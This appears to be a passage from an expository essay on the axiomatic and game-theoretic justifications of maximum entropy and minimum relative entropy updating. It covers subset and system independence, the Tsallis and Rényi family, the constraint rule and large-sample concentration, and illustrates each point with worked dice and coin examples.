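Subset independence restricts H to a sum over outcomes. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, describe the idea informally: if some probability moves from one outcome to another, no other outcome should be affected. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, give a fuller proof. Let h(x) be the derivative of H with respect to p(x). At the minimum, h(x) = α + λf(x) for every outcome in a set S, so for any three outcomes in S

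[h(x) − h(y)]/[h(z) − h(y)] = [f(x) − f(y)]/[f(z) − f(y)]

Solving the problem inside S alone leads to the same equation, so the ratio on the left cannot depend on probabilities outside S. Jizba and Korbel show that h(x) must then have the form s·u(p(x)) + t, where u is a fixed function and s and t are the same for every outcome. It follows by integration that H is an increasing function of a sum, Σ g(p(x)), so minimising H is equivalent to minimising the sum. If the prior is not uniform, g also depends on q(x).

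Invariance then restricts g. Stretching the scale of x near some point by a factor c divides both densities there by c and multiplies the length of the interval by c. The contribution to the integral stays the same if g(p, q) = c·g(p/c, q/c), and setting c = q gives g(p, q) = q·g(p/q, 1). So the quantity to minimise is

Σ q(x) φ(p(x)/q(x))

for some convex function φ of the ratio p/q. Many familiar measures still qualify, including the chi-squared measure, Σ (p − q)²/q, and relative entropy with its arguments reversed, D(q‖p).

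System independence determines φ. Take two systems with prior q₁q₂, a constraint on f₁(x₁) and a constraint on f₂(x₂). Minimising over all joint distributions gives

φ'(p/(q₁q₂)) = α + λ₁f₁(x₁) + λ₂f₂(x₂)

The axiom requires the solution to be a product p₁p₂. Writing y₁ for p₁/q₁ and y₂ for p₂/q₂, φ'(y₁y₂) has to be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating once with respect to each gives

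φ''(y) + yφ'''(y) = 0

where y = y₁y₂. The solution is φ''(y) = k/y, so φ(y) = k y ln y plus a constant and a multiple of y. Those extra terms add the same amount for every p, because p and q both sum to one. What remains is kΣ p ln(p/q), and k must be positive for the solution to be a minimum.

An example with two coins shows what goes wrong with other choices of φ. A player gives probability 1/4 to each of the four possible results, then learns that each coin has a .7 chance of heads. She learns nothing about any connection between the coins.

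| Measure to minimise | Both heads | First only | Second only | Both tails | Second is heads, given first is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, D(p‖q) | .490 | .210 | .210 | .090 | .700 |
| Chi-squared | .450 | .250 | .250 | .050 | .833 |
| Reversed, D(q‖p) | .514 | .186 | .186 | .114 | .621 |

Suppose the prior q describes two independent fair coins, and the revised distribution p must give each coin a .7 probability of heads. Minimizing relative entropy, D(p‖q), keeps the coins independent, so seeing tails on the first leaves the probability of heads on the second at .7. Minimizing chi-squared instead makes the coins dependent, and seeing tails on the first raises that probability to .833. Minimizing the reversed divergence, D(q‖p), also makes them dependent, but seeing tails lowers the probability to .621.

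The example depends on the player having learned about both coins. If she had learned only about the first, then by the equation above p/(q₁q₂) would depend on x₁ alone, and any φ would leave the second coin at 1/2 and independent of the first.

### The correction of 1983

The second step used changes of scale, which make sense only for continuous quantities. For a finite list of outcomes, invariance means only that relabelling the outcomes relabels the answer. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, acknowledged that the original axioms, restricted to the discrete case, do not imply the discrete version of the rule. They fixed this by adding the axiom that the posterior equals the prior if the new information is consistent with the prior.

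To see why the discrete case needs this axiom, consider the function

Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)ᵃ]

for a fixed number a. It satisfies the four discrete axioms for every a, and its posterior is proportional to q(x)ᵃ exp(λf(x)). With a = 1 it is relative entropy. With a = 0 it ignores the prior and gives MaxEnt. With a = 2, a person with the prior (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) who learned nothing at all would change it to (.643, .286, .071). The added axiom leaves only a = 1. Caticha and Giffin obtain the same result by extending their own version of subset independence to the whole space of outcomes, so that someone with no new information keeps her prior.

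### Independence that a person believes and independence she knows

Two critics argued that system independence, as Shore and Johnson used it, goes beyond consistency. In *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference* (1986), Karbelkar found that consistency alone allows a wider class of functions, essentially ∫ p(x)[p(x)/q(x)]ˢ dx, with the logarithm as a particular case. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), Uffink judged that the uniqueness proofs were flawed or rested on unreasonably strong assumptions.

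Caticha and Giffin attribute the difference to whether the player believes or knows that two systems are independent. If she only believes it, her prior is a product, but she searches over all joint distributions, including correlated ones, so requiring the answer to be a product restricts φ. If she knows that the coins are independent, she can impose independence as a constraint and search only among products. Consistency then requires only that a joint calculation under this constraint agree with two separate ones. In the coin example, every row of the table becomes .490, .210, .210, .090, so the example no longer favours relative entropy.

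A whole family of measures passes this weaker test. With s renamed η, to match Caticha and Giffin, it is

D_η(p‖q) = [Σ p(x)^(1+η) q(x)^(−η) − 1] / [η(1 + η)]

For product distributions, the sum in the numerator factorises into a sum for the first system times a sum for the second. Each factor is positive, so the best product consists of the best distribution for each system separately. Karbelkar conjectured that no other functions pass, and Caticha and Giffin proved it for identical systems. Their proof leads to the equation

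yφ'''(y) + (1 − η)φ''(y) = 0

which is the equation from the two-system argument with an undetermined constant, η. Requiring products outright sets η to zero.

The family includes several measures already mentioned. As η approaches 0 it becomes D(p‖q), and as η approaches −1 it becomes D(q‖p). At η = 1 it is half the chi-squared measure. The entropies of Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis belong here too. Rényi's entropy of order a is ln(Σ pᵃ)/(1 − a), and Tsallis's is (Σ pᵃ − 1)/(1 − a). Both rise and fall together, so maximising either gives the same distribution. With a uniform prior, it is the one that minimises D_η for a = 1 + η. (Physicists usually write q for the order, which here stands for the prior.)

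### What the other posteriors look like

Minimising D_η subject to E[f] = F makes (p/q)^η a linear function of f. When the constant term of that function is positive, one can write the solution as

p(x) = q(x)[1 + ηλf(x)]^(1/η) / Z

with λ and Z chosen to satisfy the constraint and make the probabilities sum to one. As η goes to zero, the bracket becomes exp(λf(x)), which is the MRE posterior. For a fair die with mean 4.5, the family gives these distributions:

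| η | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chi-squared) | .024 | .081 | .138 | .195 | .252 | .310 |
| 1/2 | .042 | .077 | .124 | .181 | .249 | .328 |
| 0 (relative entropy) | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |
| −1/2 | .064 | .082 | .109 | .151 | .225 | .369 |
| −1 (reversed) | .071 | .085 | .106 | .140 | .206 | .392 |

The straight line is the member of the family with η = 1, so the objection applies to the distribution that seemed a natural alternative at the start.

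The differences grow at the extremes. With η = 1, face 1 gets zero probability for any required mean of 14/3 or more, although means up to 6 are possible and the player has no evidence that face 1 is impossible. Later conditioning cannot make that probability positive again. The exponential form gives every face a positive probability for any mean strictly between 1 and 6. A negative η has the opposite tendency. If a quantity x has no upper limit, a flat reference density and a fixed mean, a negative η makes the posterior fall off as a power of x, whereas MRE makes it fall off exponentially. Such heavy tails are the main reason physicists became interested in the other members of the family.

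Members of the family also give different results for a series of reports. Suppose the player learns first that the mean is 4 and then that it is really 4.5. Under MRE, as in the earlier die example, the first report makes no difference, and the probability of face 1 ends at .054. With η = 1, each report contributes a linear factor, and the two multiply to give a quadratic. Face 1 then ends at .042 after both reports but .024 after the second alone, so the discarded figure still affects her answer. Only MRE (η = 0) avoids this, which is a reason to prefer it that does not involve independent systems.

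*Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* also requires that the total information gained when the probability of a single proposition changes be the same whatever intermediate values the probability passes through. The gain must then be a difference, G(new) − G(old). A second condition, that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the gain unchanged, makes G a logarithm. Relative entropy is the average gain, weighted by the new probabilities. The paper assumes that a person should minimise this average, which does not follow from the conditions on a single proposition.

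### Must every system have the same η?

Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and try to recover the logarithm from it in two steps. First, they argue that η must be the same for every system. They reason that two people with the same prior and the same information must reach the same conclusion, so η cannot depend on who makes the inference. It might still depend on the system. Suppose one system on Earth has the value η₁, an independent one in a distant galaxy has η₂, and the combined system has η. A joint calculation with η agrees with separate calculations that both use η, so η₁ = η = η₂. Any other system independent of the distant one must also have this value, even if it is correlated with the one on Earth.

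This consistency argument works if a single function of the joint distribution, with the form D_η, has to cover the combined system. Someone who wanted to keep two values of η could reject that requirement and rank pairs of distributions by D_η₁ for the first system plus D_η₂ for the second. For systems she knows to be independent, this gives the same result whether she treats them separately or together. But she has to remember which system is which, and her ranking applies only to product distributions, so she would have no measure to use if she later learned of a correlation. The case for a universal η therefore depends on wanting one method for all problems.

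In his 2021 review, Caticha defends the wish for a general method on practical grounds. He argues that someone who had to choose a method to suit each problem would not know which to use when she knew little about the problem. This is a good reason to design a general method, but it does not show that special-purpose methods are inconsistent.

The claim that η cannot be personal is also open to question. Caticha accepts that two people may start from different priors, so he already allows some personal differences to affect the conclusion. He could reply that a prior records what someone has learned, whereas a personal η would change how she responds to new information, and a theory of updating is supposed to regulate those responses.

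### Does statistical mechanics settle the value?

In the second step, Caticha and Giffin appeal to experience. Consistency does not determine the value of the universal η, so they look for systems in which inferences using a known value have repeatedly succeeded. Jaynes had shown that the standard methods of statistical mechanics follow from maximising Shannon entropy, which corresponds to η = 0. Those methods work for physical, chemical and biological systems in or near thermal equilibrium, and Caticha and Giffin know of no exceptions. Since η is universal, they conclude that it is zero everywhere.

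The success of an exponential distribution is evidence about the measure and the constraint together. With any other η, a physicist can recover the same distribution by fixing the expected value of exp(ηλE), where E is the energy, instead of the mean of E. Conversely, Korbel (2026) notes in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* that the distributions associated with Tsallis entropy also arise from maximising Shannon entropy under a suitable constraint on the tail. He concludes that an observed distribution does not by itself determine the entropy.

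Physicists have good reason to treat mean energy as the natural constraint, since energy is conserved and systems exchange it until their temperatures are equal. An expected exponential of energy, with a coefficient that has to match the answer, looks contrived. So statistical mechanics supports the logarithm, but this depends on a physical judgement about what to constrain. That support is relevant to a die or an economic forecast only if all systems share one η.

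Caticha's 2021 review returns to a stronger requirement, that independence be preserved unless a person receives explicit information about correlations. He presents this as a criterion for designing a useful method. He thinks independence deserves a privileged place because scientists can study part of the universe only if they can neglect most of the rest. On this account, the logarithm can be justified without experimental evidence, but the requirement again goes beyond consistency.

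### The dispute since 2013

In 2013, Pressé and colleagues revived the argument to object to deriving power laws from Tsallis entropy. They found that when the data do not connect two systems, using Tsallis entropy requires combining their probabilities by a rule other than multiplication. They called the resulting correlations spurious because nothing in the data supports them. The table of coins shows these correlations for orders 2 and 0. They also pointed out that researchers often choose the order by fitting it to data, and questioned the use of a variational principle to infer a distribution that is already fully known.

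Their alternative is to keep the logarithm and put the structure into the constraint or the prior. Fixing the expected value of ln x, for example, multiplies the prior by exp(λ ln x), or x^λ, a power law. Benoit Mandelbrot had used such a constraint in the 1950s to study word frequencies.

Tsallis replied that his entropy is meant for strongly correlated systems, which lie outside Shore and Johnson's assumptions. In their *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"* (2015), Pressé and colleagues answered with the example of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which neighbouring spins influence one another. Its probabilities have the ordinary exponential form, and its correlations come from a constraint on pairs of spins, so correlation alone is no reason to abandon logarithmic entropy.

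In a 2019 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, Jizba and Korbel defend the wider class. They argue that separate constraints on two systems do not imply that the systems are uncorrelated. They read Shore and Johnson's axiom as requiring only that a joint calculation give each system the same distribution as a separate calculation would. Shannon entropy becomes the unique choice only with a further axiom, which they call strong system independence, that lets one treat disjoint subsystems as independent. Korbel argues again in 2026 that this stronger condition adds information and should not be imposed on someone who knows only the separate constraints.

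One can check the weaker condition on a small example. Take two quantities with values 1, 2 and 3, a uniform prior over the nine pairs, and a required mean of 2.5 for each. For η = 1/2, solving for one quantity alone gives the probabilities (.101, .298, .601). Solving for both together, without imposing independence, gives each quantity (.104, .292, .604). The condition requires the two results to match exactly. They do if one searches only among product distributions, as Karbelkar's version allows. The wider class therefore passes the test when a person already knows that the systems are independent, but can fail it when she leaves the correlations open, which is the situation Jizba and Korbel have in mind.

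It is also hard to interpret η as a description of how systems interact. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), Jizba and Korbel connect the order of the entropy to the correlations in the system. But in the two-coin example with η = 1, the coins become negatively correlated if both have a .7 chance of heads. If the second coin instead has a .3 chance, they become positively correlated, and both land heads with probability .25, compared with .21 for independent coins. If both have a .5 chance, they are uncorrelated. The sign of the correlation depends on the individual biases, which the player has information about, even though she has none about the connection between the coins.

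One of the two physical examples Jizba and Korbel use to support their case concerns a pair of qubits, quantum systems with two levels each. Qubits can be entangled, meaning they have correlations that no mixture of separately prepared states can reproduce. The only data are the expected value b of an observable that involves both qubits. For b between about .414 and .5, maximising the standard entropy gives an entangled state, although an unentangled one also fits the data. Maximising an entropy of order 2 or more avoids this. The standard method therefore does not always minimise entanglement, which matters to someone who plans to rely on entanglement for communication. But the constraint applies to the pair jointly, so the example does not involve separate information about two systems. A physicist who wants an unentangled state whenever one is available could impose that directly.

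The other example is the momentum of particles produced in proton collisions. The data fit a family of distributions with a parameter between 1.05 and 1.10, where 1 would give the exponential form. Jizba and Korbel explain that the apparent temperature varies between collisions, and that the observed distribution is an average over these temperatures. Ordinary probability theory shows that averaging exponential distributions over an uncertain temperature can produce a power law, so this explanation does not require a different entropy either.

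A side dispute concerned Rényi entropy. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, argued that it violates both system independence and subset independence. Jizba and Korbel answered in a *Comment* on that paper (2019) that Rényi entropy belongs to Uffink's class and so fits the axioms. In their reply, Oikonomou and Bagci divided the positive numbers at 1 and found that the Rényi solution for the whole range did not match the solutions for the two parts. However, they used the same multiplier in all three cases. The solutions agree if each part has its own multiplier, chosen to give the right mean there. The axiom is about posteriors and does not require equal multipliers, so Jizba and Korbel are right about subset independence. On system independence, the coins support Oikonomou and Bagci if the axiom requires a product.

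Recent papers have turned to how to choose a member of the family. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, propose that a uniform distribution should give no information about the order of an entropy. Rényi entropy meets this condition because a uniform distribution over n outcomes has Rényi entropy ln n at every order, whereas its Tsallis entropy changes with the order. For a given order, the two entropies still produce the same posterior, so the proposal affects how one estimates the order from data but does not determine the order. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends the wider family to practitioners wherever strong system independence fails, with applications in economics and ecology.

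Much of the disagreement comes from how each side interprets a uniform joint distribution. For Jizba and Korbel, it represents having no information, including none about whether the systems are related. In MRE it is a prior, and a person who holds it already believes that the two coins are independent. If she does not believe that, she should start from a different prior, such as (.3, .2, .2, .3), under which the coins tend to land the same way. After she learns that each has a .7 chance of heads, MRE gives (.527, .173, .173, .127), which keeps the association she began with. Preserving independence is therefore a reasonable requirement for belief revision, because it is part of preserving the prior. The requirement has less force for someone who uses the uniform distribution only as a starting point for MaxEnt and has no view about correlations.

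### An argument from the worst case

A different justification comes from game theory. The mathematician Flemming Topsøe published a version in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, developed it at length. A forecaster announces a distribution p, an outcome x occurs, and she suffers a loss of −ln p(x). The loss is small if she gave the outcome a high probability and infinite if she ruled it out. To bring in the prior, measure her loss relative to what it would have been had she announced q:

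−ln p(x) + ln q(x) = −ln[p(x)/q(x)]

A negative value means that she did better than her prior. If she knows only that the outcome comes from some distribution r with E[f] = F, and she wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss, she should announce the MRE posterior.

The proof is short. Let p* be the MRE posterior. The earlier proof that p* is closest to the prior used the fact that ln(p*/q) has the same average, D(p*‖q), under every r that meets the constraint. If she announces p*, her expected relative loss is therefore −D(p*‖q) for every permitted r, so this is also the worst case. Now suppose she announces some other distribution p. One of the permitted possibilities is r = p*, and under that distribution her expected relative loss is

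−D(p*‖q) + D(p*‖p)

The worst case for p is at least this bad, and because the last term is positive, it is worse than the worst case for p*.

For the die with mean 4.5, the MRE posterior has an expected improvement of 0.178 over the fair-die prior, whatever the actual probabilities are. The straight line can do worse than the prior. If the die lands on 1 with probability .3 and on 6 with probability .7, the mean is 4.5, but the straight line's expected loss is 0.150 greater than the prior's. Minimizing the reversed measure, D(q‖p), always gives an expected improvement, but it can be as small as about 0.019, when the die shows only 4 and 5, half the time each.

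The argument relies on the logarithmic loss rather than on axioms about independent systems or subsets. Weather forecasters often use the quadratic loss, which is the sum of squared differences between the announced probabilities and the actual result. With that loss, the same reasoning favours the straight line for this die. Grünwald and Dawid extend the theory to other losses, each with its own generalised entropy. One defence of the logarithm is that, for three or more outcomes, it is essentially the only smooth loss that encourages honest forecasts and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Whether that property matters depends on what the forecast is for.

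This argument uses the prior in an unusual way, as a benchmark for her losses. If she measures her losses without that benchmark, the same proof leads to MaxEnt, however uneven her prior was. She has a reason to announce the MRE posterior only if she wants to limit her losses relative to what she would have lost by announcing her prior.

Minimising the worst-case loss also means guarding against every distribution with the right mean, even one that the forecaster has good reason to think very unlikely. A Bayesian with opinions about which distributions are likely would instead minimise her average loss over them. For the logarithmic loss, this means announcing the average of those distributions, weighted by their probabilities. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy.

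## Where does a moment constraint come from, and can a sample average supply it?

MRE takes the expected value F as given. In the opening example, a trusted source told the player that the expected score was 4.5, but people rarely receive information in that form. A gambler has a record of past tosses, a physicist has a theory and some measurements, and a forecaster may have an expert's opinion. Each has to turn this information into a constraint on a probability distribution before applying the rule.

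### The constraint rule

A moment constraint usually comes from calculating the average of f in a sample and requiring the posterior to have that average as its expected value. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink calls this step the constraint rule. He finds Jaynes's justification for it unsatisfactory and investigates several other ways of building constraints from data. The choice of method can change the resulting probabilities a great deal.

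Suppose ten tosses of a die average 4.5. The constraint rule requires a mean of exactly 4.5, and with a fair-die prior MRE then gives face 6 a probability of .347. But the average of ten tosses of a fair die has a standard error of about 0.54. A more cautious player might require only that the mean be within one standard error of 4.5, which is between 3.96 and 5.04. MRE then sets the mean to 3.96, the value in that range closest to her prior mean of 3.5, and gives face 6 a probability of .240. If she allows two standard errors, the range includes 3.5, so she keeps her prior and face 6 stays at .167.

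She also has to choose which average to use. Caticha (2012) points out in *Entropic Inference* that anyone who has the individual results can also average their squares, their cubes or any other function of them. Using all these averages doesn't solve the problem, because the frequency of each face is itself an average, and imposing all six frequencies makes her posterior equal to the sample frequencies. If no 1 came up in ten tosses, she would rule out face 1 permanently.

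By the law of large numbers, the average of a very large sample is very likely to be close to the expected value F. This removes most of the doubt about F but does not determine which function f to constrain.

### Knowing the quantity and knowing its value

Caticha thinks that many errors in applying maximum entropy come from treating different states of knowledge as the same constraint. He distinguishes four states, by whether a person knows that the expected value of f is relevant to her problem and whether she knows what that value is.

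| | Value F known | Value F unknown |
|---|---|---|
| f known to be relevant | Type A | Type B |
| f not known to be relevant | Type C | Type D |

The best case is a complete set of type A constraints, which contains everything needed to answer the question. Caticha thinks reliable predictions are guaranteed only in this case. Whether a set is complete depends on the question. For example, the expected energy of a gas is enough to predict whether it will be in thermal equilibrium with another system, but not to predict where a particular molecule will be.

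Type B is the usual case in physics. Physicists never know the expected energy of a system, and critics have asked how they can use it as information. Caticha answers that they know energy is the relevant quantity, so they can derive the exponential family of distributions with λ still unknown, and then find λ with a thermometer or estimate it from other data.

The player who hears "4.5" from a trusted source and knows nothing else about the die has a type C constraint. Caticha considers her posterior the best available on that information, but it may still predict badly. In a type D case she knows neither that f matters nor what its expected value is, so she has no constraint to impose and should leave f out.

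By this classification, a set of data with no background knowledge is type D. The entropic method then gives no answer, because nothing singles out one average from the rest. Caticha allows an exception when the question is about f itself, since its expected value must then be relevant. This exception covers more questions than it seems to, because a probability is also an expected value. The probability of a 6, for example, is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 on face 6 and 0 elsewhere. If one person wants that probability, another wants the mean score of the same die, and each constrains only the quantity in question, they will generally end with different distributions for the die. The exception therefore can't replace knowledge of how the die behaves.

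Caticha leaves the question of how to recognise a relevant quantity to each case. For physical experiments, he cites Jaynes's criterion that a detail is irrelevant to predicting a result if experimenters can reproduce the result without controlling that detail.

### What the average of past tosses supports

In 1978 Jaynes described the 4.5 as the average of N past tosses and asked about the next toss. The information is then an ordinary event, the set of sequences of N tosses that average 4.5, so a player with prior probabilities for the sequences can condition on it.

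A three-sided die with faces 1, 2 and 3 keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose the player knows that the die is fair, and that four tosses averaged 2.5, for a total of 10. The tosses were either two 2s and two 3s, which can come in six orders, or one 1 and three 3s, which can come in four. These ten sequences are equally likely. If she now picks one of the four tosses at random, the probabilities that it was a 1, 2 or 3 are

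.10, .30, .60

For a mean of 2.5, MRE gives (.116, .268, .616). The two answers get closer as the number of tosses increases. Eight tosses with the same average give (.105, .289, .605), twenty give (.112, .276, .612), and a hundred give (.115, .269, .615).

This is an instance of the conditional limit theorem. Given that a large number of independent draws from q have an average of F, any one of those draws has approximately the MRE posterior as its distribution. Mathematicians proved several versions of the theorem in the 1970s and early 1980s.

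We can see why by replacing q with the MRE posterior p for every toss, which multiplies the probability of each sequence by exp(λ × total)/Z^N. Sequences with the same average have the same total and so get the same factor, which leaves their probabilities given that average unchanged. Since p has mean F, an average of F is expected under p, and learning it barely changes the probabilities for any single toss. Given that average, a toss from the record therefore has nearly the distribution p under q too.

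Csiszar's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extends the result from averages to more general convex sets of permitted distributions, including some that contain no closest distribution. It also proves that the draws behave almost like independent draws from the limiting distribution. Four tosses are too few for that, because if one was a 1, the other three must all have been 3s.

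Physicists use the same mathematics. The online notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, updated in July 2025, point out that in a very large system at equilibrium, one can use Gibbs's exponential distribution instead of Boltzmann's, which is awkward to calculate with. Both give a small part of the system a distribution of the same form.

The form of the report matters even here. Suppose the player learns only that the average of a long series was between 2.4 and 2.6. The limit is then (.154, .292, .554), the MRE posterior for a mean of 2.4 rather than for the midpoint. With a fair die, averages near 2.4 are much more probable than averages near 2.6, so almost all the sequences in the range have averages near 2.4. The theorem also needs tails that fall off fast enough. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, and learning the average of a long series of draws from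 it barely changes the probabilities for a single draw.

### The next toss

Jaynes asked about the next toss, but the theorem is about one of the tosses that were averaged. If the player knows that the die is fair and the tosses are independent, each face still has probability 1/3 on the next toss, however far the average was from 2, as in the earlier coin example.

The average can affect her prediction if she is unsure of the chances of the faces. In a LessWrong discussion of *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, one reader describes how to calculate the prediction directly. She multiplies the probability of each possible record given the average by the probability of the next result given that record, then sums over the records. The reader notes that this is very different from choosing a distribution by constrained optimisation.

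For the three-sided die, suppose her prior is flat over all possible chances, so that every combination of counts is equally likely before the tosses. Only two combinations give an average of 2.5 in four tosses. For each of them, Laplace's rule of succession adds one to each of the three counts. The table compares her probabilities for faces 1, 2 and 3 with the two cases in which the die is fair.

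| | 4 tosses | 20 tosses | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toss in the record, fair die | .100, .300, .600 | .112, .276, .612 | .116, .268, .616 |
| Next toss, fair die | .333, .333, .333 | .333, .333, .333 | .333, .333, .333 |
| Next toss, flat prior over chances | .214, .286, .500 | .152, .261, .587 | .125, .250, .625 |

A reader's comment on *Putting in the numbers* explains the last limit. The sets of chances with a mean of 2.5 form a line segment from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 0, 3/4). A flat prior gives the midpoint, which is close but not equal to the MRE posterior, and another prior would give another point on the segment. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) makes numerical comparisons of this kind for fifteen dice problems, partly to find out when one may set an expectation equal to an average.

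One kind of prior knowledge does lead to the MRE posterior for the next toss. Suppose the player knows that the chances have the form q exp(λf)/Z, with only λ unknown, which is a type B constraint. She can then learn λ from the tosses by Bayes's theorem. If π(λ) is her prior density for λ and f̄ is the average of f in the sample, Caticha's calculation, in the sign convention used here, gives

E[f] = f̄ + (1/N) d ln π(λ)/dλ

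at the most probable value of λ. The last term shrinks as N grows, so a large sample justifies the constraint rule. A small one may not.

Suppose the tosses of a six-sided die average 4.5, and her prior for λ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. She is then fairly sure that no face is more than about 1.5 times as probable as its neighbour. The most probable λ gives a mean of 4.03 after ten tosses, 4.42 after a hundred, and 4.49 after a thousand.

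In 1978 Jaynes defended the constraint rule with a similar calculation that left out the prior for λ. Caticha calls the conclusion "doubly wrong" because setting E[f] equal to f̄ requires both a relevant f and a prior whose effect is negligible.

### The physics of the spots

Jaynes also had a physical reason for constraining the mean score. A critic had asked whether anything in the physics of dice made his distribution plausible. Gaifman and Vasudevan quote his reply, which starts from how people make dice. Hollowing out the spots removes ivory, and the paint does not make up for the lost weight. Opposite faces have seven spots between them, so the imbalance is one spot between faces 3 and 4, three between 2 and 5, and five between 1 and 6. For a very small displacement of the centre of gravity, the differences in probability should be proportional to these numbers:

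(p₄ − p₃) : (p₅ − p₂) : (p₆ − p₁) = 1 : 3 : 5

On this reading, the mean score is relevant because it measures the defect in the die. The constraint describes a lasting property of the die, so it applies to the next toss as much as to the earlier ones. A player who accepts the physics can estimate the defect from the average of past tosses, but one who is certain that the die is fair will attribute even a remarkable average to chance.

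The physics supports the choice of f better than it supports the exponential formula. Jaynes's ratios make the probabilities rise in a straight line. For a mean of 4.5, they give the straight-line distribution of the first table, from .024 to .310, not the MRE posterior, in which the differences between opposite faces are in the ratio 1 : 3.1 : 5.7. For a slightly uneven die with a mean of 3.6, the two distributions agree to within .0004 on every face. But Jaynes gave the argument for very small displacements, and a mean of 4.5 is far outside that range. Gaifman and Vasudevan report that he made further assumptions about how the die was manufactured, which led him to a convex distribution instead of a straight line.

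Without a physical reason to prefer the score, the player could just as well constrain the mean of another labelling of the faces. Gaifman and Vasudevan consider one that adds 3 to each score and starts again from 1 after 6, so that face 1 becomes 4 and face 4 becomes 1. Whatever mean she learns, MRE will give faces 2 to 5 a total probability of at most 2/3 if it is the mean score, and at least 2/3 if it is the mean of the new labels. For a mean of 4.5, the totals are .598 and .720. She would therefore know something about her posterior as soon as she chose the labelling, before learning the mean. That is reasonable if she has evidence that the score is the physically important quantity, but not if her choice is arbitrary.

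*Maximum Entropy: Clearing up Mysteries* restates Jaynes's die problem as an experiment with six possible outcomes, performed N times with an average result of 4.5. Removing the die's physical properties, such as its ivory and centre of gravity, also removes the reason to think that a mean of arbitrary labels is relevant to the next result.

Gaifman and Vasudevan give a parallel case with an urn. They do not think a person can choose her probabilities from a mean alone if she knows nothing about how the proportions of objects in the urn came about. But if someone drew the urn at random from a large collection of urns that all have the same mean, the problem may be well-posed, and applying the method would then be justified.

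### How strongly do the frequencies concentrate?

Jaynes arrived at another argument from large samples through his work with data from real dice. After finishing his 1978 paper on Rudolph Wolf's records of dice tosses, he recalculated some entropies while checking a computer program. He recalls in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989), written in 1979, noticing by accident that NΔH was always half the chi-squared value he had published. ΔH is the difference between two entropies, and chi-squared is the usual statistic for how badly observed frequencies fit a hypothesis.

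The Pythagorean identity explains the coincidence. Let p be the MaxEnt distribution, and let r be a set of frequencies with the same averages. With a uniform prior the identity reduces to

H(p) − H(r) = D(r‖p)

and when r is close to p, D(r‖p) is approximately ½ Σ (r − p)²/p. Multiplying by N gives half of chi-squared.

The concentration theorem follows from the same approximation. Among all sequences of N tosses with a given average, 2N[H(p) − H(r)] has approximately a chi-squared distribution when N is large. For six faces and one average, the distribution has four degrees of freedom, so the quantity is below 9.49 in 95 percent of the sequences. With 1,000 tosses averaging 4.5, this means that the entropy of the frequencies is within 0.005 of its maximum, 1.614, in 95 percent of the sequences. The straight-line frequencies have an entropy 0.018 below the maximum, and fewer than one in a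 million of the sequences have an entropy that low.

For 20 tosses, the same formula allows a shortfall of 0.237, which is enough to include the straight line and even a record with five each of faces 3 to 6. With only two tosses, an average of 4.5 rules out faces 1 and 2, and a toss from the record is equally likely to be 3, 4, 5 or 6. But MRE gives faces 1 and 2 a combined probability of 0.133.

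For this reason, Teddy Seidenfeld doubted that facts about large samples could justify using the rule in small ones. A player who knows N can do the exact calculation, which weakens the possible defense that the rule is only an approximation when N is small. A player who has no sample, only a report of an expected value, needs a different argument for using the rule.

The theorem also counts every sequence equally, which assumes that the die is fair and the tosses independent. Someone who assumes this will conclude that the frequencies in a long record were almost certainly close to the MaxEnt distribution, but will still give each face a probability of 1/6 on the next toss. To use those frequencies to predict the next toss, she has to allow that the die may be biased, and then the count of sequences alone no longer determines how probable each record is.

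### When the value is uncertain

Someone who has only an estimate of F can loosen the constraint. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, distinguish two ways information enters a Bayesian calculation. Direct observations go into the likelihood, while information about expected values restricts the prior over hypothetical frequency distributions, either exactly or within a tolerance of the stated value.

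One simple way to build in a tolerance is to drop the condition E[f] = F and minimise

D(p‖q) + (E[f] − F)²/(2τ²)

where a larger τ makes a departure from F less costly. The posterior still has the exponential form, but now

E[f] = F − τ²λ

so its mean is somewhere between the prior mean and F. With F equal to the sample average, this is the same equation as Caticha's for a normal prior on λ with standard deviation s, if τ² = 1/(Ns²). The ten tosses in the earlier example correspond to τ² = 2.5, and the thousand to 0.025. The comparison gives the tolerance a meaning that a player can check against the size of her sample and her opinion of the die.

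Another approach is to keep the constraint exact but put a probability distribution on its value. *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, a 2005 NASA paper (not the 2025 paper of the same name), does this for a three-sided die whose mean is estimated by experiment. Each value of the mean has its own MaxEnt distribution, so a probability density for the mean can be converted into a density for the probabilities of the faces. If 25 tosses average 2.5, the standard error is about 0.14. The MaxEnt probability of face 3 is .616 for a mean of 2.5, .71 for a mean one standard error higher, and .53 for a mean one standard error lower. The statistician David Bickel goes further and treats the set of permitted distributions as random.

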